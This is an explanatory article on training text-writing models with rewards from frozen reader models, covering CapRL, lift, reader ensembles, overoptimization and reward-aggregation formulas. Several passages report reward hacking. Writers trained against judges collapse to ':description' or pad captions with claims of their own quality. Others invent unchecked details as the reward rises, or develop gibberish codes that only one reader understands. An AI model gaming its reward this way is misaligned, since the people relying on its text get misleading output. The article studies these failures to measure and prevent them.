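# Training generated text against several reader models and checking it on held-out readers

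## Scoring text by whether a reader can use it

Language models write text for others to use, such as image captions, explanations of proofs, hints for students, and instructions for other programs. One way to train a model to write such text is to give the text to a second model, have that model attempt a task, and score the text by how well it does. For example, a caption is good if a reader who cannot see the picture can use the caption to answer questions about it.

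The writer is the model that produces the text. A reader is a model that receives the text and attempts a task whose result a program can check. The reader reward is the reward the writer gets for the reader's success. Papers on the subject use other names, such as captioner or teacher for the writer and student or verifier for the reader.

Scoring text by whether a reader can use it is attractive mostly for practical reasons. If the reader answers a multiple-choice question, scoring the answer only requires checking one letter. Comparison with a reference caption gives low scores to good captions that differ from it, because a photograph has no single right caption, and human ratings are slow and expensive.

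### One training step

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to image captions. The writer is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters that accepts images and text. The reader is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which accepts only text and never receives the image.

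In one training step the writer receives an image and samples several different captions for it. The reader receives each caption together with multiple-choice questions about the image, and picks an option for each question. A program compares the picks with the answer key. The caption's reward is the share of correct picks:

R(c) = (1/N) × (number of the reader's N answers that match the key)

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compares a group of captions of the same image. It subtracts the group's average reward from each caption's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four captions earn 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, the average is 0.50, so the best caption gets about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the middle two get zero. Training makes the best caption more likely and the worst one less likely. The reader is frozen, meaning that its weights never change,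 so only the writer learns.

Xing and colleagues shuffle the answer options each time they ask the reader a question. Language models tend to pick certain positions in a list more often than others, whatever the question. With a fixed order, a caption could be rewarded just because the right answer was in a favored position. Asking several times with new shuffles averages out this bias. The trained writer averaged 47.3 on five benchmarks with one question per caption and 48.4 with four, with no further gain from eight.

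The questions need filtering because some can be answered without the image. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote five per image, and even a poor caption earns credit on a question such as the color of a stop sign. The team therefore had Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer each question four times with the image and four times without it, and kept the questions it usually got right with the image and usually got wrong without it. This left about 75,000 images with their questions. Training on a 20,000-item sample of the rejected questions instead gave results that were 1.1 points worse on average. Xing and colleagues attribute the modest size of this loss to the strictness of the filter, which also rejected questions with only slight faults.

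### Results and successors

Xing and colleagues evaluated the captions with Prism, which has the same two stages as the training. One model describes the image, and a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the description. Training raised the writer's average across eleven benchmarks from 39.9% to 48.3%, level with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model 24 times its size. The gains varied widely. The score rose from 40.2 to 64.8 on questions about infographics, but only from 22.6 to 23.4 on the mathematics benchmark MathVision, perhaps because the reader's own mathematical ability limits the score there.

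The test reader was a fine-tuned version of the same Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that had supplied the reward, so these figures don't show whether the text works for other readers. A second experiment gives better evidence that it does. The team captioned a large image collection with the trained writer and used a million of the captions to pretrain other vision-language models. One of these, built on the unrelated language model InternLM2.5-7B, averaged 59.6 on twelve benchmarks, against 57.4 after pretraining on another caption set, DenseFusion-1M. The two sets contained different images, but the new captions also scored higher, 59.9 to 57.1, in a further test with a Qwen-based model and identical images.

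*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and added questions about when things happen. Its four-billion-parameter writer rose from 41.2 to 47.5 on the video version of the Prism test, where a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 46.0.

A reader reward can vary continuously instead of scoring each answer as right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a writer that receives a question and its solution and must explain how to get from one to the other. One term of the reward is the log-probability that a student model assigns to the correct solution given the explanation. A second term favors explanations in which every step is a plausible continuation for a student that has seen only the question.

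### Lift: subtracting what the reader could do anyway

A reader's score mixes what the text supplied with what the reader could already do. Lift separates the two:

lift(t) = S(x, t) − S(x, no text)

S(x, t) is the reader's success rate on task x after reading text t. Suppose the reader solves one problem 80% of the time unaided and 85% of the time with text A, and another 10% of the time unaided and 50% with text B. Text A has the higher raw score, but text B has eight times the lift because it raises the success rate by 40 percentage points, compared with 5 for text A.

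Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LineupRL*, where they trained a writer to describe time series, which are sequences of measurements such as the flow of a river. The reader had to pick the described series out of four candidates. When the three decoys were shuffled, reversed or spliced copies of the true series, the reader picked correctly 72.5% of the time without any caption, compared with 25% for random guessing. A caption that raised accuracy to 75% would have looked useful but added only 2.5 percentage points. The team switched to decoys from other real series with a similar average, spread, minimum and maximum.

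In *WST*, Ge, Li and Huang (2025) use lift as the reward. A small "teacher" model writes instructions for a larger "student" model. For each problem, the reward is the student's average score with the instructions minus its average over ten unaided attempts. Instructions do not always help, and those from GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, slightly lowered results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For their trained teachers, Ge and colleagues report relative gains of 45% on GSM8K and 98% on MATH-500, a harder set.

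Ten attempts give only a rough baseline. If the student's true unaided success rate is 50%, the average of ten attempts will typically miss it by about 16 percentage points. Lift on a single problem is therefore noisy, though the errors mostly cancel over a whole benchmark.

Subtracting the reader's unaided score matters more for measurement than for learning. *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor model on the improvement of simulated students, and notes that a frozen student's unaided score does not depend on the tutor. Maximizing lift is therefore equivalent to maximizing raw success. In GRPO, for example, subtracting the same constant from every reward in a group of four lowers the group's average by that constant, so each reward's difference from the average stays the same.

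Without an unaided baseline, a tutor gets credit for problems that its students could already solve by themselves. The students in *Sherpa* solved 36% of the test problems unaided, 48.6% with the untrained tutor, and 69.0% after lessons from the trained tutor. The trained tutor's lessons therefore raised the score by 33 points, and the untrained tutor could already produce nearly 13 of those.

### Useful to whom?

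Lift belongs to a text and a reader together, never to the text alone. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this idea a mathematical form. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, an encrypted message carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded one, because a codebreaker with unlimited computing power could recover everything. The 2020 definition starts instead from a set V of predictors, the ones that a given reader is able to use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can reach when it guesses Y from X. In other words, it measures how badly the best available predictor still does. The usable information in X about Y is the improvement over having nothing to go on:

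I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

This equals Shannon's quantity when V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only ordinary readers of English, the encrypted message has a value near zero and decrypting it raises that value, an increase that is impossible under Shannon's theory. The formula has the same form as lift, but uses log-probability instead of a success rate.

Usable information is never negative on average, because its definition lets the predictor ignore the input, but it can be negative for a single text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates the per-text version and interprets a negative value as a sign that the model would do better without the input. With a frozen reader, even the average can be negative, because nothing makes the reader ignore a misleading text. The instructions from GPT-4o-mini are an example of this.

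### Readers and judges

A judge's score is an opinion of the text, such as a rating out of ten, whereas a reader uses the text to do a task and a program checks the outcome against an answer fixed in advance. Reward models are judges in this sense, because they learn from comparisons to predict which of two texts a person would prefer.

Xing and colleagues tried two judges in place of their reader. One was a reward model whose training data contained many short captions, and it gave short captions higher marks. The writer's captions shrank during training until it produced only the string ":description". The other judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favored long captions, and the writer learned to produce long, irrelevant passages, including repeated claims that the caption was of high quality. On the Prism test, these two writers scored 38.4 and 42.5, while the writer trained with a reader scored 48.3.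 The first writer was worse than before training.

The judges there were different models from the reader, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as a judge in one run and as a reader in two others. Training with the judge again produced a writer that praised its own captions. On one benchmark, the share of human or reference descriptions implied by that writer's captions fell from 0.296 before training to 0.118. The share reached 0.400 for the writer whose reader picked series from a lineup.

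But their other reader, which answered questions about the series as in *CapRL*, did badly. The writer trained with it was worse than the untrained model at making a series identifiable, scoring 0.599 against 0.751 on the benchmark CaTS-Bench. The writer trained with the judge scored 0.694. The problem was largely the questions. Only 28% of the machine-written ones passed a check against the raw numbers, and most of those were only about where the highest or lowest value fell.

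Some judges also work well. *VCap* (2026) reports a captioning model trained against a reward model that scores correctness, completeness and text quality, with no question answering in training. The captioning model averaged 66.58 on visual question answering, compared with 66.56 for the *CapRL* model. Reader and judge scores therefore differ more in what they mean, and in how a writer is likely to exploit them, than in which is reliably better. Later sections use some evidence from judges and reward models because much of the careful measurement has been done on them.

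### Overoptimization, best-of-n and the KL penalty

Any score that stands in for something else can stop tracking it. Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher reward still means better text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized a language model against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

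Besides reinforcement learning, they used best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes n texts, and the one with the highest score is kept. A larger n makes the selection stricter, but it also makes it more likely that the scoring model overrates the chosen text.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over texts has moved from where it began. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the best of 16 texts and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The gold score under best-of-n followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines.

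A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the writer near its starting point. *CapRL* includes this penalty, but *SafeCap* (2026), which trains captions for safety decisions with a frozen text-only reader, leaves it out of its main runs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, with or without a penalty. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

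How far a model can safely move from its starting point depends on the quality of the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further divergence brings no benefit and risks a decline. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats. A frozen reader is not trained on comparisons, so the formula does not apply directly, but a weaker score probably still supports less optimization.

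Reader rewards show the same pattern. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked a captioner's reward alongside the factual correctness of its captions. Late in training, correctness dropped markedly while the reward kept rising. They attribute this to the questions constraining only the details they ask about. A captioner that adds more detail will cover more questions, and nothing penalizes it for inventing the rest. On their correctness test, the *CapRL* model scored 66.91, slightly below the 67.77 of the model it started from. *SafeCap* acknowledges that a text-only reader cannot catch such inventions because it has no access to the image.

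Yang and colleagues also saw captions grow longer. In their training runs without a limit, more than 30% of the captions became so long that the system cut them off. They added a reward term that gives full marks up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) and falls to zero at 3,072. Even with this term, the trained writer covered more of the reference content on the video benchmark Dream-1K than before (45.4% against 33.4%), but with lower precision (82.3% against 89.4%). Yang and colleagues argue that part of the drop in precision comes from true details that the shorter references omit, though they acknowledge some hallucination too.

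Tang and colleagues took a more direct approach by adding a second reward, in which a model that does see the image checks individual claims from the caption. Their two-billion-parameter writer's question-answering score then rose from 50.05 to 52.80, and its correctness score rose slightly, from 70.19 to 70.57.

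## How text overfits to a single reader model

A writer that trains against one frozen reader for long enough can learn that reader's quirks. Its text may then earn a high reward but be useless to other readers. Wang, White and colleagues (2021) showed this early on in *Calibrate your listeners!*, using networks small enough to let them train dozens of readers and look for the cause.

### A game with three pictures

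Their experiment is a reference game with three pictures of colored shapes, one of which is the target. The writer (the "speaker") sees the pictures, knows the target, and produces a message of at most ten tokens. The reader (the "listener") sees the pictures and the message and picks one picture. If the target is a red circle and another picture shows a red square, "the red circle" helps the reader tell them apart, but "the red shape" doesn't because it describes both.

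Wang and colleagues first trained the readers on correct captions and then froze them. Results from the training readers enter the writer's reward, while the held-out readers are used only to check the writer's text. The held-out readers learned from different games but from the same kind of captions. Every reader picked the target at least 92% of the time when given a real caption, so a held-out reader's failures on the writer's text are not due to a lack of ability.

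The writer learned only from the reader's picks and had no prior knowledge of English. In one version, the writer and readers had a vocabulary of only the 15 tokens that occur in the captions. In the other, they had the whole vocabulary of the language model GPT-2, about 51,000 tokens, although the readers' training captions still described only shapes and colors. The table gives the share of correct picks, averaged over ten training runs. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

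| Reader | Games | 15-token vocabulary | 51,000-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reader | Seen in training | 99% | 98% |
| Training reader | New | 90% | 94% |
| Held-out reader | Seen in training | 80% | 37% |
| Held-out reader | New | 80% | 36% |

With the large vocabulary, the writer did almost perfectly with its training reader and barely better than chance with held-out readers. Testing on new data, the usual check for overfitting in machine learning, would have missed this failure, because the writer's score fell only four percentage points on new games, compared with about 60 with a new reader.

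The messages also looked wrong. Only 1% of the writer's tokens came from the captions' vocabulary. For one red shape, it wrote "suppressed suppressed Mix".

With the small vocabulary, accuracy with held-out readers stayed at 80%. That is ten points below the training reader's score on new games, so some overfitting happened there too. But the writer could use only words like "red" and "circle", and all the readers had learned what those words mean.

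### Why nonsense can earn a high score

The reader turns each picture i into a list of numbers f(i) and the message u into another list g(u). It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a match score f(i)·g(u) for each picture. The probability that it assigns to picture t is then

L(t | u) = exp(f(t)·g(u)) / (sum of exp(f(i)·g(u)) over the three pictures)

Only the differences between the match scores affect the probabilities, and the exponential magnifies those differences. Match scores of 8, 2 and 1 give the first picture a probability of 99.7%.

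Training on captions adjusts each token's numbers until "red" matches red pictures. The token "suppressed" never occurs in a caption, so its numbers stay at their random starting values. Ideally, the reader would give each of the three pictures a probability of one third when it sees such a token, but training doesn't reward this because the training data contain no meaningless messages. The random numbers will match some pictures better than others, so the reader can give one picture a probability close to one even when the message is meaningless.

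Other kinds of networks behave similarly. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that a common type of image classifier is almost always highly confident about inputs far from its training data. Their result applies to networks that compute functions made of straight-line pieces. The readers here are a different kind of network, so the result makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

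The writer then learns to produce these messages during training, which reduces the loss −log L(t | u) for the target t. This loss is close to zero when the reader is confident and right, and 1.10 when the reader splits its probability evenly. It has no term for whether the message is English. An untrained writer chooses tokens more or less at random, and only about 15 in 51,000 belong to the captions, so nearly everything it writes is nonsense. Some of that nonsense happens to make the reader favor the right picture, and training makes the writer more likely to produce it again.

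The training method speeds up this overfitting. Wang and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax, which passes gradients back through the reader to the writer's choice of tokens. Each update is therefore based directly on which tokens would raise that reader's score.

The result is a private code built from one reader's random reactions. The code works on new games because the reader matches "suppressed" to a picture based on how the picture looks, and new games contain the same shapes and colors. A held-out reader has a different random initialization, so the code fails with it.

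### Thirty readers instead of one

If the cause is misplaced confidence, a reader with better calibration should prevent the problem. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the single reader with a reader ensemble, which is two or more training readers whose scores a formula combines into one reward. They used the average probability:

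L(t | u) = (1/n) × (L₁(t | u) + … + Lₙ(t | u))

An invented example shows why averaging over readers helps. Suppose every reader gives the target a probability of 0.95 when shown the caption "red circle", and one reader gives it 0.98 when shown a nonsense token. Training against that reader alone favors the nonsense token, because its loss is 0.02 and the caption's is 0.05. Now suppose there are 30 readers, and each responds to the token confidently but in its own way. If about ten give the target 0.98 and the other twenty give it about 0.01, the average probability is 0.33 and the token's loss rises to 1.10. The caption's loss is still 0.05, so training now favors the caption.

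The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how many readers are enough. If each reader's reaction to a meaningless token were an independent one-in-three guess, about 17,000 of the 51,000 tokens would work by luck on one reader for a given picture. With ten readers, fewer than one token on average would work on all of them. Messages of several tokens allow many more combinations, so lucky ones still exist, but training is much less likely to find them.

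Wang and colleagues tried ensembles of 10, 20 and 30 readers. As the ensemble grew, the accuracy gap between training readers and held-out readers closed, and the writer still did well on new games. With 30 readers, 48.4% of the writer's tokens came from the captions' vocabulary, up from 1%. For a gray shape, the writer trained with one reader produced strings such as "ESEESE FDAWHAT", while the writer trained with the ensemble produced "gray gray gray".

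That is useful to a reader but it isn't good English, and about half of the tokens still came from outside the captions' vocabulary. Other evidence on meaning is weaker. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the writers' words and the true captions in GloVe, which places words with similar meanings close together. Summed over all the words in a message, the distance was 10.4 for the ensemble's writer and 13.0 for the single reader's, with a margin of 2.4 to 3.6 on each figure. For the first word alone, the distances were almost equal, at 8.5 and 8.7. The improvement with held-out readers is much clearer than any return to natural language.

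They also tried using dropout on a single reader in place of an ensemble. Dropout randomly switches off a share of a network's units each time it runs, so running one reader 30 times gives 30 slightly different sets of probabilities to average. The writer overfitted just as before, no matter how many runs were averaged, and raising the share of disabled units from 10% to 20% or 30% made no difference.

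A separate test of the readers' confidence fits this outcome. Wang and colleagues measured how evenly the readers spread their probability over the three pictures when given real captions, messages from the ensemble's writer, and nonsense from the single reader's writer. The single reader and its dropout copies were confident about the nonsense, while the ensemble was much less certain. The test covers the kind of text that training against a single reader produces, but it does not show how confident readers are about random strings.

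The dropout copies fail because they share one set of trained weights, including the random numbers attached to "suppressed". Disabling a few units changes the match scores a little, but the copies mostly give the same picture the highest score. Averaging their 30 similar, confident answers therefore still gives a confident answer.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) had measured this effect in image classifiers by counting how often two networks assigned different labels to the same image. Networks that started from different random weights reached similar accuracy but disagreed on many images. Variants of a single trained network, made by dropout or other changes to its weights, gave predictions close to the original's. The contrast was larger for harder datasets and stronger networks. The readers in Wang and colleagues' ensemble differed in both starting weights and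 training data, so that experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Fort and colleagues' results suggest that different starting weights alone would have produced much of the disagreement, at least for small networks trained from scratch.

Averaging is only one way to combine readers, and taking the lowest score is another.

### Readable text can overfit too

Wang and colleagues call the slide into nonsense "semantic drift": the writer's messages work for its reader but depart from the meanings and conventions of natural language. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) had already distinguished three kinds of drift in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. Semantic drift, in their narrower sense, is a mismatch between the words and the picture, as when their writer model used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift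 occurs when the reader takes a meaning from a message that a person would not.

Their game used two cartoon scenes, so chance was 50%. When a writer and a reader learned together from scratch, the reader picked the right scene 98% of the time, but people did so only 50% of the time. Because the writer and reader could both change, they could agree on a code, which is called co-adaptation. *Emergent Communication* (2022) divides the training loss in such games into two parts, one for how well messages distinguish the inputs and one for how well the writer and reader fit each other. Only the second part overfitted substantially, although the writer also needed it to develop a language that worked on new inputs.

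Lazaridou and colleagues also found pragmatic drift in flawless English. In one experiment the writer could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. When training changed only how the writer chose, its reader scored 88% and people scored 92%. When training also changed the image-processing networks of both models, the reader's score rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the writer chose "Mike has a hat", which would have passed a check for fluency or accuracy but was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the reader picked correctly because the two models had come to associate the sentence with some other detail of the picture.

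A frozen reader model can't learn new conventions with the writer, but the writer can still learn to exploit how the reader already responds. Lazaridou and colleagues trained several writers against a frozen reader. They updated one writer's whole language model, with a KL penalty, and it scored 81% with the reader and 75% with people. Another writer could only choose among captions from a fixed captioning model, and it scored 88% with the reader and 87% with people. Limiting what the writer can change seems to protect against overfitting, although this comparison covers only a few writers and one game.

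Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Know your audience*, rewarded a writer for making its text work for one reader and fail for another:

reward = (accuracy of the favored reader) − (accuracy of the other reader)

Both readers were pretrained, but they perceived the pictures differently. A color word, for example, helps a reader that sees color but not one that sees only grayscale. Singh and colleagues trained only the adapter between the writer's image encoder and its language model, and the writer learned to adjust its descriptions to such differences.

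Text can therefore serve one reader and not another without becoming gibberish. Singh and colleagues deliberately sought this difference, which an ordinary reader reward does not target, so their result doesn't show how often such specialization arises by accident. It does show that a gap between readers need not come from a defect in the text, since a color word is a good clue even if a reader that sees only gray can't use it.

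### From small networks to language models

Much of what went wrong in Wang and colleagues' game depends on conditions that no longer hold when the writer and reader are both pretrained language models. Their writer had never been trained on English, and their readers had never been trained on most of their own vocabulary. A pretrained writer already produces fluent text, and a pretrained reader has been trained on nearly all its tokens in context. GRPO also sends no gradients through the reader, so it can only reinforce texts that the writer samples, and a pretrained writer rarely samples gibberish.

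These conditions make a collapse into nonsense less likely, but they don't rule it out. The *CapRL* writer that ended up producing only ":description" was a pretrained model, though its reward came from a judge. Milder drift is also possible. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) trained three language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Other models then read parts of the written reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to.

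For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from models that had learned from worked solutions. Separate runs of the same model, trained on the same data with different random seeds, also had more trouble following each other. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. The Qwen model showed no such drift. It could already solve many of the problems, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. The Llama and Gemma results show that pretrained models can develop private habits of language when nothing rewards them for being understood. These models did not overfit to a reader, because no separate reader took part in the reward.

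Testing a text on new tasks can show that it works on new content, but if the same reader attempts every task, the tests can't show that it works for other readers. This is true no matter how well the reader knows English.

Research on prompts gives some idea of how large the difference can be. Here the writer is an automatic search for the best prompt for one model, and that model is the training reader. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) tested five-token prompts optimized to get a model to complete facts, such as the city where Dante was born. Prompts optimized for BERT-base gave 50.1% correct answers with BERT-base, 32.3% with T5-large and 4.7% with GPT-2. Their average across fifteen models was 26.9%, about the same as always giving the most common answer for each type of fact.

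Using a second model helped in some cases. When BERT-base proposed candidate tokens and T5-large chose among them, the average rose to 29.5%, and T5-large did better with these prompts (44.5%) than with prompts optimized for itself alone (42.0%). When GPT2-medium chose instead, the average was 27.0%, essentially no improvement. Combining T5-large and GPT2-medium did worse than using either model alone. These models date from around 2019, and two readers is far fewer than the 30 in the picture game, but the results suggest that the choice of readers matters as well as their number.

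Prompts usually transfer better between more recent models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models improved the second model's puzzle solving and 16 made it worse. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model made five others worse. Training for a reader's success can also produce text that suits people. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), people responded faster to messages from writers trained to be both understood and brief.

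A text can succeed with other models without being natural language. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes prompts optimized on the model Vicuna that are mostly unintelligible to people. On every other model tested except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of these prompts produced responses that earned the top rating for faithfulness to the original prompt. In the picture game, held-out readers exposed the nonsense because they reacted to it differently. Language models trained on similar text may react to some nonsense in the same way, in which case adding more of them to an ensemble would not remove it.

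## Combining several readers' scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs one reward per text, so a writer trained against five readers needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines their five scores into one. Wang and colleagues averaged their readers' scores in the picture game, but other formulas are possible. The rewards these formulas give differ most for texts that some readers can use and others can't, such as messages in a private code.

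### The rules on three example texts

Suppose five readers answer questions about a picture after reading a caption. Their success rates for three captions are:

- Text A: 0.70, 0.68, 0.72, 0.66, 0.69
- Text B: 0.98, 0.97, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50
- Text C: 0.95 from all five

In the table, rᵢ is the score from reader i, n is the number of readers, and λ sets the strength of a penalty for disagreement. Here λ is 1.

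| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Median | middle score | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Variance penalty | mean − λ × variance | 0.690 | 0.676 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation penalty | mean − λ × standard deviation | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| One random reader | rᵢ for a randomly drawn i | 0.69 on average | 0.72 on average | 0.95 |

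The mean uses every score, and the readers' random errors partly cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for reward models. If the errors of n reward models average out to zero, the true reward of a model trained on their mean approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many reward models. However, text B has a higher mean than text A because two very high scores outweigh three poor ones. A writer can therefore still raise its reward by exploiting the quirks of a minority of readers.

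One or two extreme scores out of five have little effect on the median, so it ranks A well above B. But the median can also be high when some readers get almost nothing from a text. Scores of 0.72, 0.71, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.04 have a median of 0.70, which is higher than text A's, although two readers fail almost completely. If each reader's result is either right or wrong, the median of an odd number of results is the majority vote.

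The strictest rule is to use the minimum score as the reward. A trick then earns a high reward only if it works on every reader. But the other four scores have no effect, so improving the text for those readers alone doesn't raise the reward.

The two penalties lie between the mean and the minimum, but their effect depends on λ. The variance of text B's scores is 0.044 and that of text A's is 0.0004, so the variance penalty ranks A above B only if λ is greater than about 0.68. This threshold also depends on the units of the scores. With percentages it would be about 0.0068, because multiplying the scores by 100 multiplies their mean by 100 but their variance by 10,000. The standard deviation has the same units as the scores, so its threshold is about 0.16 on either scale.

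Both penalties can also lower the reward when a reader's score improves. If reader 1's score on text B rises from 0.98 to 1.00 and nothing else changes, the mean rises slightly, but the standard deviation rises more. With λ = 1, the reward falls from 0.509 to 0.508. A writer could then increase its reward by making its text worse for the reader that scores it highest.

Drawing one reader at random for each training step gives the same reward on average as the mean of all the readers' scores. It takes less compute but adds noise. All the texts that GRPO compares in a group should get the same reader. Otherwise, a text can score higher just because its reader tends to give higher scores.

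Text C has the highest score under every rule. Its five scores are identical, so the mean, the median and the minimum are equal and the penalties are zero. The text might still be bad, for example because it gives away the answers, but these rules can change the ranking only when readers disagree.

### A formula that connects the mean and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all come from one expression:

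R = −β × log( (exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−rₙ/β))/n )

The combined reward R is derived by imagining an opponent who chooses how much weight each reader's score gets. The opponent tries to make the weighted average as low as possible, but faces a penalty of β times the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights. The opponent's best choice is to give reader i, whose score is rᵢ, a weight proportional to exp(−rᵢ/β). As β grows, the weights become nearly equal and R approaches the mean score. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the reader with the lowest score and R approaches that score.

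With β = 0.1, the reader with a score of 0.50 gets half of the weight on text B, and the two readers with the highest scores together get less than 1%. B's reward is 0.59, compared with 0.69 for A.

Expanding the formula gives the mean, minus the variance divided by 2β, plus further terms that depend on the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution the further terms are zero, so the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) is exact. Text B's scores are far from normal, and with β = 0.05 the full formula gives 0.56 but the variance penalty gives 0.28. Since 0.28 is far below B's worst score, no weighted average of the five readers' scores could produce it.

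Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance form for small ensembles, because the further terms are hard to estimate from a few scores. With five readers and normally distributed scores, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% of the true variance.

They also suggest using the same β as in the KL penalty on the writer, so that λ needs no tuning, though they acknowledge that the two values of β could differ. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, λ would be 50 and text B's reward would be about −1.5. Such a large penalty makes sense only if the variance accurately measures how wrong the scores might be.

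### Averaging before or after the logarithm

When the reward is a log-probability, there are two ways to average across readers, and they give different results. Wang and colleagues averaged the readers' probabilities and then took the logarithm. The other way is to average the logarithms.

Suppose one reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.02. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.50, so the loss is −log 0.50 = 0.69. Averaging the logarithms gives a loss of 1.97, the mean of the separate losses 0.02 and 3.91. If both readers give the right answer 0.50, the loss is 0.69 under either method. Averaging probabilities therefore gives the same loss to a text that splits the readers and a text that leaves both unsure, while averaging logarithms gives the split a much higher loss.

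The difference grows as a reader becomes more certain of a wrong answer. If the lower probability falls from 0.02 to 0.001, the loss rises from 1.97 to 3.46 with averaged logarithms, but only from 0.69 to 0.71 with averaged probabilities. Averaging logarithms is therefore a cautious rule, somewhat like taking the minimum, and one confused reader can dominate the result. A lower limit on the probabilities would bound that reader's influence.

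The two averages also give different training signals when gradients pass through the readers, as they did in the picture game. Averaging logarithms weights the two readers' log-probability gradients equally, while averaging probabilities weights each gradient in proportion to the probability that reader already gives the right answer. In the example, the reader at 0.98 would get 98% of the weight, and the other reader, for which the text most needs improving, would get 2%.

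### Two defects of the minimum

If the reward is the minimum of the readers' scores, a weak reader can determine it for nearly every text. Suppose a strong reader solves 60% of the problems unaided and a weak reader solves 10%. With text X they solve 80% and 40%, and with text Y they solve 62% and 42%. Y gets the higher reward, 0.42 to 0.40, even though it barely helps the strong reader.

Subtracting each reader's unaided score before taking the minimum partly corrects this. X's lifts are 20 and 30 percentage points and Y's are 2 and 32, so X now gets the higher reward, 20 against 2. The subtraction doesn't affect training with one reader or a mean, but it does with a minimum, because the readers' unaided scores differ and subtracting them can change which reader is lowest.

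The correction is partial because readers also differ in how much they can gain. A reader that solves 95% unaided can gain at most 5 points, so it usually has the smallest lift. A reader too weak to use any text also keeps the minimum near zero, and the writer then learns almost nothing from the other readers.

The minimum's other defect is that noise can lower it on average. Suppose five readers each have a 70% chance of succeeding with a text, and each makes ten attempts. Some will score below 70% by chance, so the lowest of the five observed rates will average about 53%. Suppose that with a second text, four readers always succeed and the fifth has a 55% chance. The lowest observed rate will then average 55%. The second text therefore gets a higher average reward, although its weakest reader is less likely to succeed.

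More attempts reduce this bias. With 100 attempts per reader, the first text's expected minimum is about 0.65. Noise also affects the penalties, because chance differences between readers look like disagreement, but the size of the penalties depends on λ.

Hahami and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that the minimum score can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses the lowest of several reward estimates as a worst-case reward.

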